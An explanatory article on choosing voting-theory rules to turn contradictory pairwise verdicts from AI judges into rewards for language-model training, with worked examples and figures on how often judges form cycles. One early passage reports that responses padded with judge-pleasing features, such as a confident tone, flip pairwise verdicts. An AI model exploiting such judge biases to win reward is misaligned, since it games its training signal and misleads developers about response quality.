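# Choosing a rank aggregation rule for cleaning AI preference feedback

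## What does it mean to clean AI preference feedback?

Rank aggregation is the task of combining many judgments about the same items into a single ranking. Voting theorists have studied it since the eighteenth century, with candidates as the items and voters as the judges. In training large language models, the items are alternative responses to one prompt, and the judge is usually a second language model that picks the better of two responses at a time. Its picks can contradict each other. For example, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can match. Training requires a consistent reward for each response, so "cleaning" the feedback means replacing the contradictory judgments with a single ranking and computing the rewards from it.

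### How comparisons become rewards

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the earlier method, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, people see two outputs of a model and say which they prefer. Developers use those preferences to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any response, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. In RLAIF, an AI system makes some or all of the comparisons.

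Many recent systems skip the fitted reward model and collect comparisons during training. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such training loop. The model being trained writes a group of responses to one prompt. A judge, which can be a language model or a person, compares two responses at a time and returns a verdict that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each comparison is one judge call. Once the judge has compared every pair, a program turns the verdicts into one reward per response and rescales the rewards within the group. The training algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable, and the loop repeats with new prompts. Liu and colleagues ran it on 1,000 user queries, with at most eight responses per group and hence at most 28 pairs to judge.

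Having the judge score each response out of ten would be simpler, because scores cannot form a cycle and need no aggregation, but the scores bunch together. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on open-ended work such as travel planning and found that the judge's scores for one group fell between roughly 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 1. When the judge scored the same response repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as they did between different responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so a narrow band makes that noise larger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model from the company Reflection, reports the same problem. Separate scores confined each group to about a quarter of the reward range, and pairwise verdicts worked better.

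Comparisons can be easier to fool than absolute scores, though. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features to responses that appeal to a judge without improving the answer. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with only 9% for absolute scores. So the argument for comparisons is that they separate close responses better, not that they are harder to fool. Cleaning won't help here, because a judge that always favors a confident tone will rank responses by how confident they sound, leaving no contradictions for a rule to find.

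The comparisons have to be converted back into numbers because GRPO and its relatives weight the update for each response by that response's reward, and they cannot take "A beat B" as an input. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an exception, since it trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes an online version that trains directly on the judge's preferences. This approach doesn't need a ranking, but it doesn't resolve contradictions either. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, those preferences become three conflicting training pairs.

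### The majority graph and its cycles

Suppose the judge compares responses A, B and C in pairs, with five calls per pair. A beats B in four calls, B beats C in four, and C beats A in three. A pair's margin is the first response's wins minus the second's, so the margins are 3, 3 and 1.

The majority graph has a point for each response and, for each pair, an arrow from the response that won more calls to the other. If no pair is tied, the graph is called a tournament. In this example the arrows run from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, forming a closed loop, or cycle. Larger groups can contain longer cycles, but any tournament with a cycle contains one of length three, so three responses are enough to show the difficulty.

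There are six ways to rank them, and each ranking contradicts at least one arrow. An arrow that a ranking contradicts is called a reversed arrow for that ranking.

| Ranking, best first | Reversed arrows | Sum of their margins |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C→A | 1 |
| B, C, A | A→B | 3 |
| C, A, B | B→C | 3 |
| A, C, B | C→A, B→C | 4 |
| B, A, C | A→B, C→A | 4 |
| C, B, A | A→B, B→C | 6 |

No ranking is consistent with all three arrows, because whichever response is ranked first lost to another response. No set of rewards is consistent with them either. The first two arrows require A's reward to exceed B's and B's to exceed C's, so A's reward must exceed C's, but the third arrow requires C's reward to exceed A's.

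Making the rewards probabilistic doesn't help either. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers often use to fit reward models, sets the probability that A beats B at exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards for A and B. This is above one half exactly when r_A is larger than r_B, so the same argument applies. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of such reward models.

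An aggregation rule can choose which arrows to reverse. The choice does not seem arbitrary, because the ranking A, B, C overrules one narrow verdict in the table, whereas C, B, A overrules two clear ones. A crude method can produce rewards here without looking for cycles, by using the share of calls each response won. A won six of its ten calls, B five and C four. But if the judge had answered only one call per pair, with the same three winners, each response would have one win and one loss, so all three rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group.

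### Where contradictions come from

A single judge may answer inconsistently. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a judge comparing two responses of nearly equal quality can prefer either one on a repeated call. Liu and colleagues interpret cycles as the result of such random error and report them in 5–9% of evaluations. If they are right, a true order exists and the rule tries to recover it, so "cleaning" is the right word. More calls per pair should also help. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent judgments are each right with the same probability, above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as their number grows.

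Disagreement between judges is a different matter. Take three voters, each with a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other by majority. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it with three equal groups of voters and majorities of two thirds. None of the voters made a mistake, and asking them again would get the same answers. A developer who pools the verdicts of three judge models, or of many human annotators, can therefore create cycles even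 if no single judge or annotator has cyclic preferences.

The same table also describes a single judge with several criteria, if accuracy, clarity and brevity take the place of the voters. If the judge prefers whichever response is ahead on two of the three, its preferences will form a cycle every time the comparisons are repeated, even without any randomness.

There is some evidence that real criteria mostly don't conflict this badly. For Beam, human annotators rated responses on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. A factor analysis found one dominant quality factor, which correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Cycles of this type should therefore be uncommon in ordinary conversation, but we can't infer much from this about tasks where, for instance, safety and completeness conflict. The attributes' weights also changed during training. Coverage counted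 most while the model was weak, and the gap between coverage and focus later narrowed.

If the conflict is between people or between criteria, a rule that reverses an arrow determines which majority is overruled, rather than correcting an error. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should make such decisions deliberately, using methods from social choice theory. Their reason is that fitting one reward model to feedback from diverse sources already aggregates it, in a way that is hard to inspect.

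### Cleaning during training and cleaning a dataset

Developers can apply a rule online or offline. An online rule runs inside the training loop and turns each small group of new responses into rewards, which are used only for the current updates. Offline, the rule is applied to a stored dataset of comparisons before developers fit a reward model. Mistakes in the cleaned data may then have a longer effect, because the reward model will go on to score responses that no judge ever compared. According to Liu and colleagues, the classical aggregation methods were built for offline ranking, where the goal is one global order, and their repeated use during reinforcement learning was unexplored.

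Online, a rule is needed only if the judge compares the responses in a group with each other, and many systems avoid much of that comparing. With 16 responses there are 120 pairs. NVIDIA's developers found that judging them all took too much computation for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), so they arranged the responses in a ring and compared each only with its successor, making 16 comparisons in all. A ring can contain only one cycle, which occurs when all 16 arrows point the same way round. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) they went back to judging all pairs to get a better training signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) then replaced the ring with a fixed response from another model, against which the judge compares every response in the group. Beam's developers use a fixed response too. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), one design picks a member of the group at random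 and compares the rest with it. In all these single-reference designs, the judge never compares the other responses with each other, so no cycle can arise within the group.

Zhang and colleagues point out that comparison with a single reference shows how far each response beats the reference but obscures small differences between two responses that are never compared directly. They treat judging all pairs, with each response scored by its share of wins, as the gold standard for schemes that use fewer comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes the same all-pairs reward among its baselines. The choice of aggregation rule therefore matters mainly to developers who collect dense comparisons and to anyone who holds a stored dataset with several comparisons per prompt.

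### Five rules from voting theory

The candidates for the job are mostly older than machine learning. Ramon Llull proposed voting by pairwise majorities in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus a variant of what later became the Borda count. Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda took up the two sides of that debate in eighteenth-century France, and twentieth-century authors added further rules. Five of them matter here:

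- Kemeny picks the ranking whose reversed arrows have the smallest total margin.
- Slater picks the ranking with the fewest reversed arrows, whatever their margins.
- Ranked pairs goes through the arrows from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would close a cycle with those already kept.
- Copeland orders responses by how many others they beat by majority, minus how many beat them.
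- Win rate orders them by the average share of judge calls they win against the others, which is the Borda rule when every pair receives equally many calls.

On a tournament without cycles, the first four return the same ranking, and only win rate can differ. With a cycle, they can all differ. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, equivalent to 23 judge calls on each pair. C beats A by 15 to 8, B beats C by 13 to 10, and A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs discards A's narrow win over B and returns B, C, A, as does Kemeny. Borda returns C, B, A, because C won 25 calls in total, B 24 and A 20. Copeland declares a three-way tie. Slater accepts any of the three rankings that reverse only one majority result. The same judgments therefore give the highest reward to B under two of the rules and to C under another.

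## How often do AI judges contradict themselves, and is a cycle an error?

Four of the five rules return the same ranking whenever a tournament has no cycle, so the choice among them matters only when there is one. Published figures for how often AI judges produce cycles range from 2% to 68%. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and how many responses they compared, rather than from differences between the judges.

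### What five studies measured

Liu and colleagues proposed the cycle incidence rate, the percentage of groups whose majority graph contains at least one cycle. They measured it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one good response and three worse ones for each prompt, so every group had four responses. They drew no arrow between tied responses.

An older measurement, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, used larger groups. Its 2024-era judges compared ten responses to each problem in the programming benchmark HumanEval and the mathematics benchmark MATH.

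Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, compared seven models' responses to each question. They asked the judge about every pair twice, swapping which response came first, and drew a two-way arrow between the two responses if the verdicts disagreed. Their figure is the share of responses in a contradictory cluster, which is a group of three or more responses, not all tied with each other, where following the arrows can take you from any response to any other.

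Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three small open models judge which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. They report a consistency score based on the number of cyclic triples among several hundred cases.

In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) ranked whole AI systems. They formed 3,600 profiles, each with one judge, five questions and seven systems of similar ability. For each pair of systems, they drew an arrow from the one that scored higher on more of the questions to the other.

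| Study | Judge | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Groups of four responses | 5.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Groups of four responses | 8.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Groups of ten responses, programming | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Groups of ten responses, mathematics | 38% |
| Liu, Chen and Yan | Ten judges | Profiles of seven systems | 34.7% |
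| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Single responses, in groups of seven | 68.0% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Three open models | Triples of cases | about 2–5% |

### Why the rates are not comparable

A judge that chose the winner of each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of three-response groups, because two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise preferences are cycles. With four responses there are 64 possible patterns. Of these, 24 match a ranking and the other 40, or 62.5%, contain a cycle. With ten responses, only about one group in ten million would be free of cycles.

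Group size affects good judges in the same way. Suppose a true order exists and each verdict is wrong with the same small probability, independently of the others. If only one verdict is wrong, it swaps the two items when they are neighbours in the order and creates a cycle otherwise. Three of the six pairs in a group of four are not neighbours, compared with 36 of the 45 pairs in a group of ten.

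Under this simple model, a judge that gets 2.8% of its verdicts wrong would produce cycles in 64% of ten-response groups, as GPT-4o did on programming. The same judge would produce cycles in only 8% of four-response groups, close to the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o's 38% cycle rate on mathematics corresponds to about 4% in groups of four. The conversion is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the older figures are high mostly because the groups were larger.

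At the error rates that fit GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, between 30% and 45% of eight-response groups would contain a cycle. A developer who concludes from the 5–8% figure that cycles are rare could be quite wrong about a training run with groups of eight.

Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work that found judges also contradict themselves more often when responses are similar in quality. RewardBench 2 includes a response that is supposed to be better than the rest, whereas a training group consists of responses that one model wrote to one prompt. Those responses are probably closer in quality, and if so, the benchmark understates how often judges contradict themselves during training.

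The figure from Yu and colleagues depends heavily on how they treat ties. Suppose A beats B and B beats C in both presentation orders, but the verdict on A and C changes with the order. Yu and colleagues draw arrows both ways between A and C, which completes a loop, so all three responses count as contradictory. If the cycle incidence rate were calculated with A and C recorded as a tie, there would be no arrow between them and no cycle. This probably explains why allowing the judge to declare ties raised Yu and colleagues' measure, while more ties are associated with a lower cycle incidence rate.

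In *Close and Sort*, the judge scored each response separately, so it could not contradict itself on a single question. The cycles appear only when the five questions are added up, which makes them Condorcet's paradox with questions in place of voters. The 25% baseline from coin tossing doesn't apply either, because with random scores any three systems would form a cycle only about 7% of the time. The 34.7% is therefore relevant to ranking models by pooling verdicts across prompts, but it provides little evidence about cycles among responses to one prompt.

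### Decisive and cautious prompts

The wording of the judge's instructions also changes the rate. Liu and colleagues tried four prompts on one judge, Qwen3-32B, and measured accuracy as the share of comparisons in which it picked the benchmark's good response over a worse one.

| Instruction about ties | Accuracy | Groups with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a clear winner, with five weighted criteria | 85.7% | 6.7% |
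| Prefer a clear winner, with almost no other guidance | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| Prefer a clear winner, with four ranked criteria | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| Declare a tie if in doubt, with the same four criteria | 76.8% | 2.3% |

The last two rows are close to a controlled comparison, because their prompts use the same criteria and differ mainly in their instructions for doubtful cases. The cautious prompt cut cycles by more than half but lowered accuracy by about five points.

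A low cycle rate is a good sign only if the judge also picks a winner in most pairs. A cycle among three responses requires a strict preference in every pair, so a single tie prevents one. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C equal, its verdicts don't fit any ranking, yet no cycle is recorded. A judge that always declared a tie would have a cycle rate of zero and give the model nothing to learn from.

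Part of the trade-off may be an artefact of how ties were scored. *Voting with the Graph* at one point describes its accuracy measure as excluding ties, but its published algorithm counts every comparison and gives credit only for naming the good response. If the researchers ran that algorithm, each tie counted as a miss, so a prompt that made the judge more cautious would lower measured accuracy even if the judge made no additional mistakes. The sample is also small, with four prompts and one judge.

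### The case that cycles are random error

The usual argument for cleaning assumes a true order and a judge that gets each pair right with probability p, above one half. A wrong verdict on two responses far apart in the order forms a three-response cycle with any response between them if the other two verdicts are right, which has probability p². A correct verdict forms a cycle with a given third response only if at least one of the other two verdicts is wrong, and the probability of such a cycle is at most p(1 − p). Wrong verdicts on distant pairs therefore appear in roughly p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as correct ones, or four times as many if the judge is right 80% of the time.

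This shows where the errors would be if errors caused the cycles, but it can't show that they did, because it assumes a true order exists. Hu and colleagues state the same assumption, and Liu and colleagues build it into their simulations.

For some tasks, it is reasonable to treat a cycle as an error. A program passes its tests or fails them, so a cycle that includes both working and broken programs must contain a wrong verdict. But two programs that both work may have no true order, and a judge forced to pick one chooses more or less at random. A cycle among such programs is still noise, but there is no hidden ranking for an aggregation rule to recover.

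Qwen3-32B produced fewer cycles than its accuracy would predict if its errors were independent and random. With its most accurate prompt, it failed to pick the good response in 14.3% of comparisons. If 14.3% of all its verdicts were independent random errors, about a third of the four-response groups would contain a cycle. Only 6.7% did, which fits an error rate of about 2.3%. Ties don't fully explain the difference. About 8% of pairs were tied, and even if every tie counted as a miss, the remaining errors would predict cycles in roughly 15% of groups.

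Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore be of a kind that rarely creates cycles. They may come from consistent biases, or from pairs of nearly equal quality, where an error only swaps neighbours in the ranking. Either way, cleaning will leave most of them in place, even if every cycle is an error.

### The case that some cycles are real

The first prompt in the table above could encourage cycles that come from weighing several criteria. The judge must compare the two responses on five criteria, weighted 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the judge scored each response on each criterion and added up the weighted scores, no cycle could occur. A cycle could occur if the judge instead picked a winner on each criterion and added up the weights of the criteria each response won, because the criteria can be split into three blocks of 30%, 35% and 35%, and any two blocks outweigh the third. Liu and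 colleagues concede that trade-offs of this general kind exist and that their method may then discard valid preferences.

The prompt with almost no guidance produced nearly as many cycles as the one with weighted criteria (6.3% against 6.7%), so explicit weighting can't be the main source of the cycles in these data. The judge may still have criteria of its own.

Sampling randomness doesn't explain all the contradictions either. Yu and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness from its answers, and still found contradictions everywhere. In the study by Pokharel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings across two runs on all four datasets, sometimes narrowly, but had the most cyclic triples on three of them. If cycles were only random error, we would expect the judge with the most cycles to be the least repeatable. The comparison is weak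 evidence because each ranking combined many verdicts, and averaging could hide considerable noise.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed constant as they increased the number of cases. This would have happened with any kind of noise, because they drew random subsets from one pool, and three random members of a random subset are just three random members of the pool. The result therefore doesn't support their inference that the judges' errors aren't structured as in a model where the share falls toward zero. That model assumes evenly spaced cases and errors concentrated on close pairs.

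It is easier to argue that cycles are real when the preferences come from several people. Yu and colleagues note that human annotators on one open-ended benchmark agreed only 65.7% of the time. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, with three or more annotators whose rankings come from a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Small groups of responses can still be mostly free of cycles, since the probability is under 6% when three annotators rank three responses at random.

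### How to tell them apart

Repeating the judge calls is the most informative test because the possible explanations imply different trends. The table shows the probability of a cycle among three responses when a majority vote of independent calls decides each pair.

| Calls per pair | True order, each call wrong 10% of the time | Three equally good responses | Real cycle, each arrow favoured 60 to 40 |
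|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 25% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 25% | 35% |
| 25 | almost 0% | 25% | 61% |

Equal responses and a real cycle look almost the same with one call per pair, but 25 calls per pair make them easy to distinguish. The repeated calls need some randomness, because at temperature 0 they mostly return the same answer.

A cycle that recurs on every repetition may still come from the order in which the judge reads the responses. Suppose a judge always prefers the response it reads first, and a program presents A before B, B before C, and C before A. The judge will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A every time. Swapping the order within each pair reverses all three preferences, which reveals the bias.

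Other judges can then check the remaining cycles. The direction of a cycle is more informative than its presence, because close responses would confuse two judges into producing cycles on the same group. Three responses can form a cycle in two directions, so judges who were guessing would agree on the direction half the time. Agreement well above half suggests a shared cause, which could be a real trade-off or a bias that both models picked up from similar training data. Asking for a separate ranking on each criterion would help distinguish the two. If the rankings for accuracy, clarity and brevity together reproduce the cycle, that is good evidence of a real trade-off.

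Liu and colleagues mention consensus among several judges and a search for recurring patterns as possible extensions, but they didn't test either, so the share of real cycles in AI feedback is unknown. A developer could run both tests on a few hundred groups with little compute before choosing a rule.

### Methods that keep the cycle

If the cycles are real, a developer can use a preference model that represents them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, propose the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which gives each response an ordinary reward r and a vector v. The score for response i against response j is

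r_i − r_j + v_iᵀWv_j

where W is a matrix chosen so that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the last term. In two dimensions, that term depends on the angle from one vector to the other. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle each beat the next one, which makes a cycle. The vectors have a fixed length, so the cyclic term is bounded, and a response with a large enough reward still beats all the others.

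The model needs little extra computation because the network processes each response once, as an ordinary reward model does, instead of reading every pair. The measured benefit is also small. On RewardBench 2, the model beat the best alternative by 1.23 points with one base model and 0.85 with another. These gains don't show that the benchmark contains real cycles, because the cyclic term can also capture some of the ordinary ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Their direct test of cycles used preferences they had constructed to be cyclic.

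A model of this kind outputs a preference between two responses, so using it to train a language model requires a method that works with preferences. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game in which two language models compete to write the preferred response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a mix of responses that no other response beats more than half the time. Voting theorists call the same idea a maximal lottery, which picks the winner at random using the probabilities in that mix.

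The first example in the previous section shows how this differs from a ranking. In that example, A beat B and B beat C, each by a margin of 3, and C beat A by 1. At the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A and C get 3/7 each and B gets 1/7. C has the lowest win rate and comes last in the ranking that overrules the narrowest verdict, but it gets 3/7 of the probability because it is the only response that beats A.

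If a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium puts all the probability on it, even if there is a cycle among the lower-ranked responses. Otherwise, Liu, Long and colleagues show that the equilibrium spreads the probability over at least three responses, assuming no ties. They count this as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences. The drawbacks are that users who ask the same question can get different answers, and that the method doesn't rank the responses with zero probability.

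Self-play preference optimisation, one of the algorithms for reaching such an equilibrium, uses win rate as its reward. Each update raises the probability of a response according to its average chance of beating the model's own current responses, estimated from a group. When three responses form an even cycle, win rate gives them equal rewards, which is right if the cycle is real but looks like a failure if a true order exists. The algorithm's convergence guarantee applies to the average of the successive models under its own update, so it doesn't automatically carry over to GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group.

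Keeping a false cycle can also distort the result. If C's narrow win over A was a random error and the true order is A, B, C, the equilibrium gives C, the worst response, 43% of the probability. A rule that discards the narrowest verdict recovers the correct ranking.

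## How does each rule turn the same judgments into a ranking?

Three responses are too few to show how the five rules differ. Their majority graph can contain only one cycle, and Kemeny and ranked pairs both break it at its narrowest arrow, which is why they gave the same ranking in the example with 23 voters. With four responses, cycles can share arrows, so reversing one arrow may break several cycles. The rules differ in when they reverse such an arrow.

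### Four responses and 66 judge calls

Suppose a judge compares responses A, B, C and D, with 11 calls on each of the six pairs.

| Arrow | Calls | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 11–0 | 11 |
| C→A | 10–1 | 9 |
| D→C | 9–2 | 7 |
| A→D | 8–3 | 5 |
| B→D | 7–4 | 3 |
| B→C | 6–5 | 1 |

Let m(x, y) be the margin of x over y, so m(C, A) = 9 and m(A, C) = −9. These margins are enough to compute the ranking under each of the five rules.

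B, C and D form no cycle among themselves, so every cycle runs through A. Only C beats A, so every cycle also uses the arrow from C to A. There are three:

- A→B→C→A, with margins 11, 1 and 9
- A→D→C→A, with margins 5, 7 and 9
- A→B→D→C→A, with margins 11, 3, 7 and 9

A ranking has to reverse at least one arrow in each cycle. Five of the 24 possible rankings reverse no unnecessary arrows, meaning that a cycle would remain if any one of the reversed arrows kept its original direction.

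| Ranking, best first | Reversed arrows | Number reversed | Total margin reversed | Largest margin reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | C→A | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| C, A, B, D | D→C, B→C | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| D, C, A, B | A→D, B→D, B→C | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| B, D, C, A | A→B, A→D | 2 | 16 | 11 |
| B, C, A, D | A→B, D→C | 2 | 18 | 11 |

In each of the other 19 rankings, some response is directly below one that it beat. Swapping the two restores that arrow without reversing any other, so a rule designed to preserve arrows would not choose any of these 19. Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs therefore all choose from these five rows. Slater picks the row with the fewest reversed arrows, Kemeny the row whose reversed arrows have the smallest total margin, and ranked pairs the row whose largest reversed margin is smallest.

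Eleven voters who each submitted a ranking could not have produced these counts. All eleven would have ranked A above B, and ten would have ranked C above A. Those ten would then also have ranked C above B, yet C won only five of its calls against B. A judge that answers each pair separately can produce these counts because its answers don't have to fit a single ranking.

Results from voting theory still apply, because the rules depend only on the margins and a larger electorate can produce the same margins. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) starts from McGarvey's theorem that voters with consistent rankings can produce any majority graph. The theorem's proof adds two voters for each arrow, who agree on the two options it connects and cancel out on all other comparisons. If we start with one voter who ranks A, B, D, C and add 16 such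 pairs of voters, the 33 voters produce the six margins above.

### Slater: the fewest reversed arrows

Patrick Slater proposed his rule in 1961, in *Inconsistencies in a Schedule of Paired Comparisons*, for experiments in which one person compares objects two at a time. That setting is closer to an AI judge than an election is. For a ranking R, define

reversals(R) = the number of pairs with x above y in R and m(y, x) > 0.

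Slater's rule returns the ranking that reverses the fewest arrows. This is equivalent to the minimum feedback arc set problem, which means finding the fewest arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Removing the arrows a ranking reverses leaves no cycle, because all the others point down the ranking. Conversely, as *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) explains, if removing a set of arrows leaves no cycle, some ranking agrees with all the remaining arrows and so reverses only arrows in that set.

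In the example, C→A is the only arrow that all three cycles share, so reversing it is the only way to break them all with a single reversal. The resulting ranking is A, B, D, C. It goes against the 10–1 majority for C over A but keeps a 6–5 result, because every arrow counts equally under Slater's rule, whatever its margin.

Several rankings can tie for the fewest reversals, as three did in the example with 23 voters. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) therefore counts every response that ranks first in at least one optimal ranking as a Slater winner. Having several winners is fine in an election that allows ties, but training needs one reward per response, so a developer has to pick one of the optimal rankings or average each response's position across them.

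### Kemeny: the smallest total margin

John Kemeny's rule, from *Mathematics without Numbers* (1959), gives each reversed arrow a cost equal to its margin:

cost(R) = the sum of m(y, x) over all pairs with x above y in R and m(y, x) > 0.

The Kemeny ranking is the one with the lowest cost. To find it in the example, start by asking what happens if we keep C→A. Every route from A to C would then complete a cycle, so we have to cut all three of A→B→C, A→D→C and A→B→D→C. There are three sensible ways to do this:

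- Reverse D→C, which costs 7 and cuts the two routes through D. Only A→B→C is left, and reversing B→C cuts it for 1 more. The total is 8.
- Reverse A→D, which costs 5 but leaves the longer route through B and D. Cutting that at B→D costs 3, and B→C again costs 1. The total is 9.
- Reverse A→B, which costs 11 before we have even dealt with A→D→C.

The alternative is to reverse C→A itself, for a total reversed margin of 9. Reversing D→C and B→C gives the smallest total, 8, and produces the ranking C, A, B, D. This ranking leads the two runners-up by only 1, which is less than the 2 points by which a single changed call moves a margin.

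Kemeny formulated the rule for voters who submit complete rankings. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance to all the ballots, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin* (Zwicker, 2004) uses the same definition of distance. An AI judge that compares pairs votes on one pair per call instead of submitting a ranking, so the total distance becomes the number of calls that the ranking contradicts. Every ranking of the four responses contradicts at least 15 of the 66 calls, because 15 went to the losing side of their pair. Each arrow that a ranking reverses adds its margin to this number, so the Kemeny ranking contradicts 15 + 8 = 23 calls, the fewest possible.

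Some works state the rule as a maximum instead. Bachmeier and colleagues add up m(x, y) over all pairs with x above y and choose the ranking with the highest sum. The six margins total 36, and reversing an arrow lowers the sum by twice its margin, so a ranking that reverses arrows with a total margin of c has the sum 36 − 2c. The Kemeny ranking has the sum 20. A program could find it here by testing all 24 rankings, though the number of rankings grows very quickly with the size of the group.

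Kemeny's rule may be much older than its name. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, reports that Peyton Young worked through an obscure proposal by Condorcet and concluded that it was equivalent to Kemeny's rule.

### Ranked pairs: the clearest verdicts first

Tideman introduced ranked pairs in the same paper. The procedure locks in arrows in order of margin, largest first, skips any arrow that would create a cycle, and stops once the locked arrows determine a complete ranking. In the example, the steps are as follows.

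| Arrow | Margin | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 11 | Lock | Nothing stands against it |
| C→A | 9 | Lock | The order so far is C, A, B |
| D→C | 7 | Lock | The order is now D, C, A, B |
| A→D | 5 | Skip | D→C→A is locked |
| B→D | 3 | Skip | D→C→A→B is locked |
| B→C | 1 | Skip | C→A→B is locked |

Three arrows complete the ranking, and the other three all contradict it. D comes first even though it lost to A by 8 to 3 and to B by 7 to 4. D's only win, over C, had a larger margin than either defeat, and combined with C's win over A, it put D first.

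Tideman also describes ranked pairs as a search for the ranking whose largest overruled margin is as small as possible, with ties broken by the next largest. Ranked pairs will therefore overrule any number of narrower verdicts to keep one that is slightly clearer. In the example, it reverses margins of 5, 3 and 1 to avoid reversing a 7, even though the Kemeny ranking, which reverses the 7 and the 1, has a smaller total (8 rather than 9). Tideman concedes that this strict priority might seem inappropriate, but says a rule based only on the margins seems to need it to keep near-identical candidates from affecting the result.

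*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, by Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, studies ranked pairs alongside two related rules, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle. Schulze's rule measures the strength of a path of arrows by its narrowest margin, and ranks x above y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path back. The strongest path from D to A, through C, has strength 7, and the strongest path from A to D has strength 5, so D ranks above A. Split Cycle discards the narrowest arrow in every cycle of the original graph. The three cycles in the example lose B→C, A→D and B→D, which leaves D→C→A→B. Both rules agree with ranked pairs here, but in larger groups they can differ from it, and Split Cycle can leave more than one response undefeated.

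### Copeland and win rate: a score for each response

Copeland and win rate give each response a score based on its own comparisons and then sort by score, rather than searching for a ranking.

Copeland (1951), in *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function*, a mimeographed seminar paper from the University of Michigan, gave his name to the rule that counts majority wins:

c(x) = the number of responses that x beats − the number that beat x.

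Win rate adds up margins:

s(x) = the sum of m(x, y) over all other responses y.

Tideman uses this sum as the Borda score, following a version by the economist Duncan Black that handles ties. Each response here took part in 33 calls and won (33 + s) / 2 of them, where s is its sum, so the sum gives the same order as the share of calls won.

| Response | Majority wins and losses | Copeland score | Sum of margins | Calls won |
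|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 wins, 1 loss | +1 | 11 − 9 + 5 = 7 | 20 of 33 |
| B | 2 wins, 1 loss | +1 | −11 + 3 + 1 = −7 | 13 of 33 |
| C | 1 win, 2 losses | −1 | 9 − 7 − 1 = 1 | 17 of 33 |
| D | 1 win, 2 losses | −1 | 7 − 5 − 3 = −1 | 16 of 33 |

Copeland ties A and B at the top and C and D below them. Whenever a tournament has a cycle, Copeland ties at least two responses. In a group of n responses, the numbers of wins can all differ only if they are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1. The response with n − 1 wins then beat every other response, the next beat all but the first, and so on, so there is no cycle. Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs force an order even when there is a cycle. Ties aren't necessarily a defect for training, since two responses can have equal rewards.

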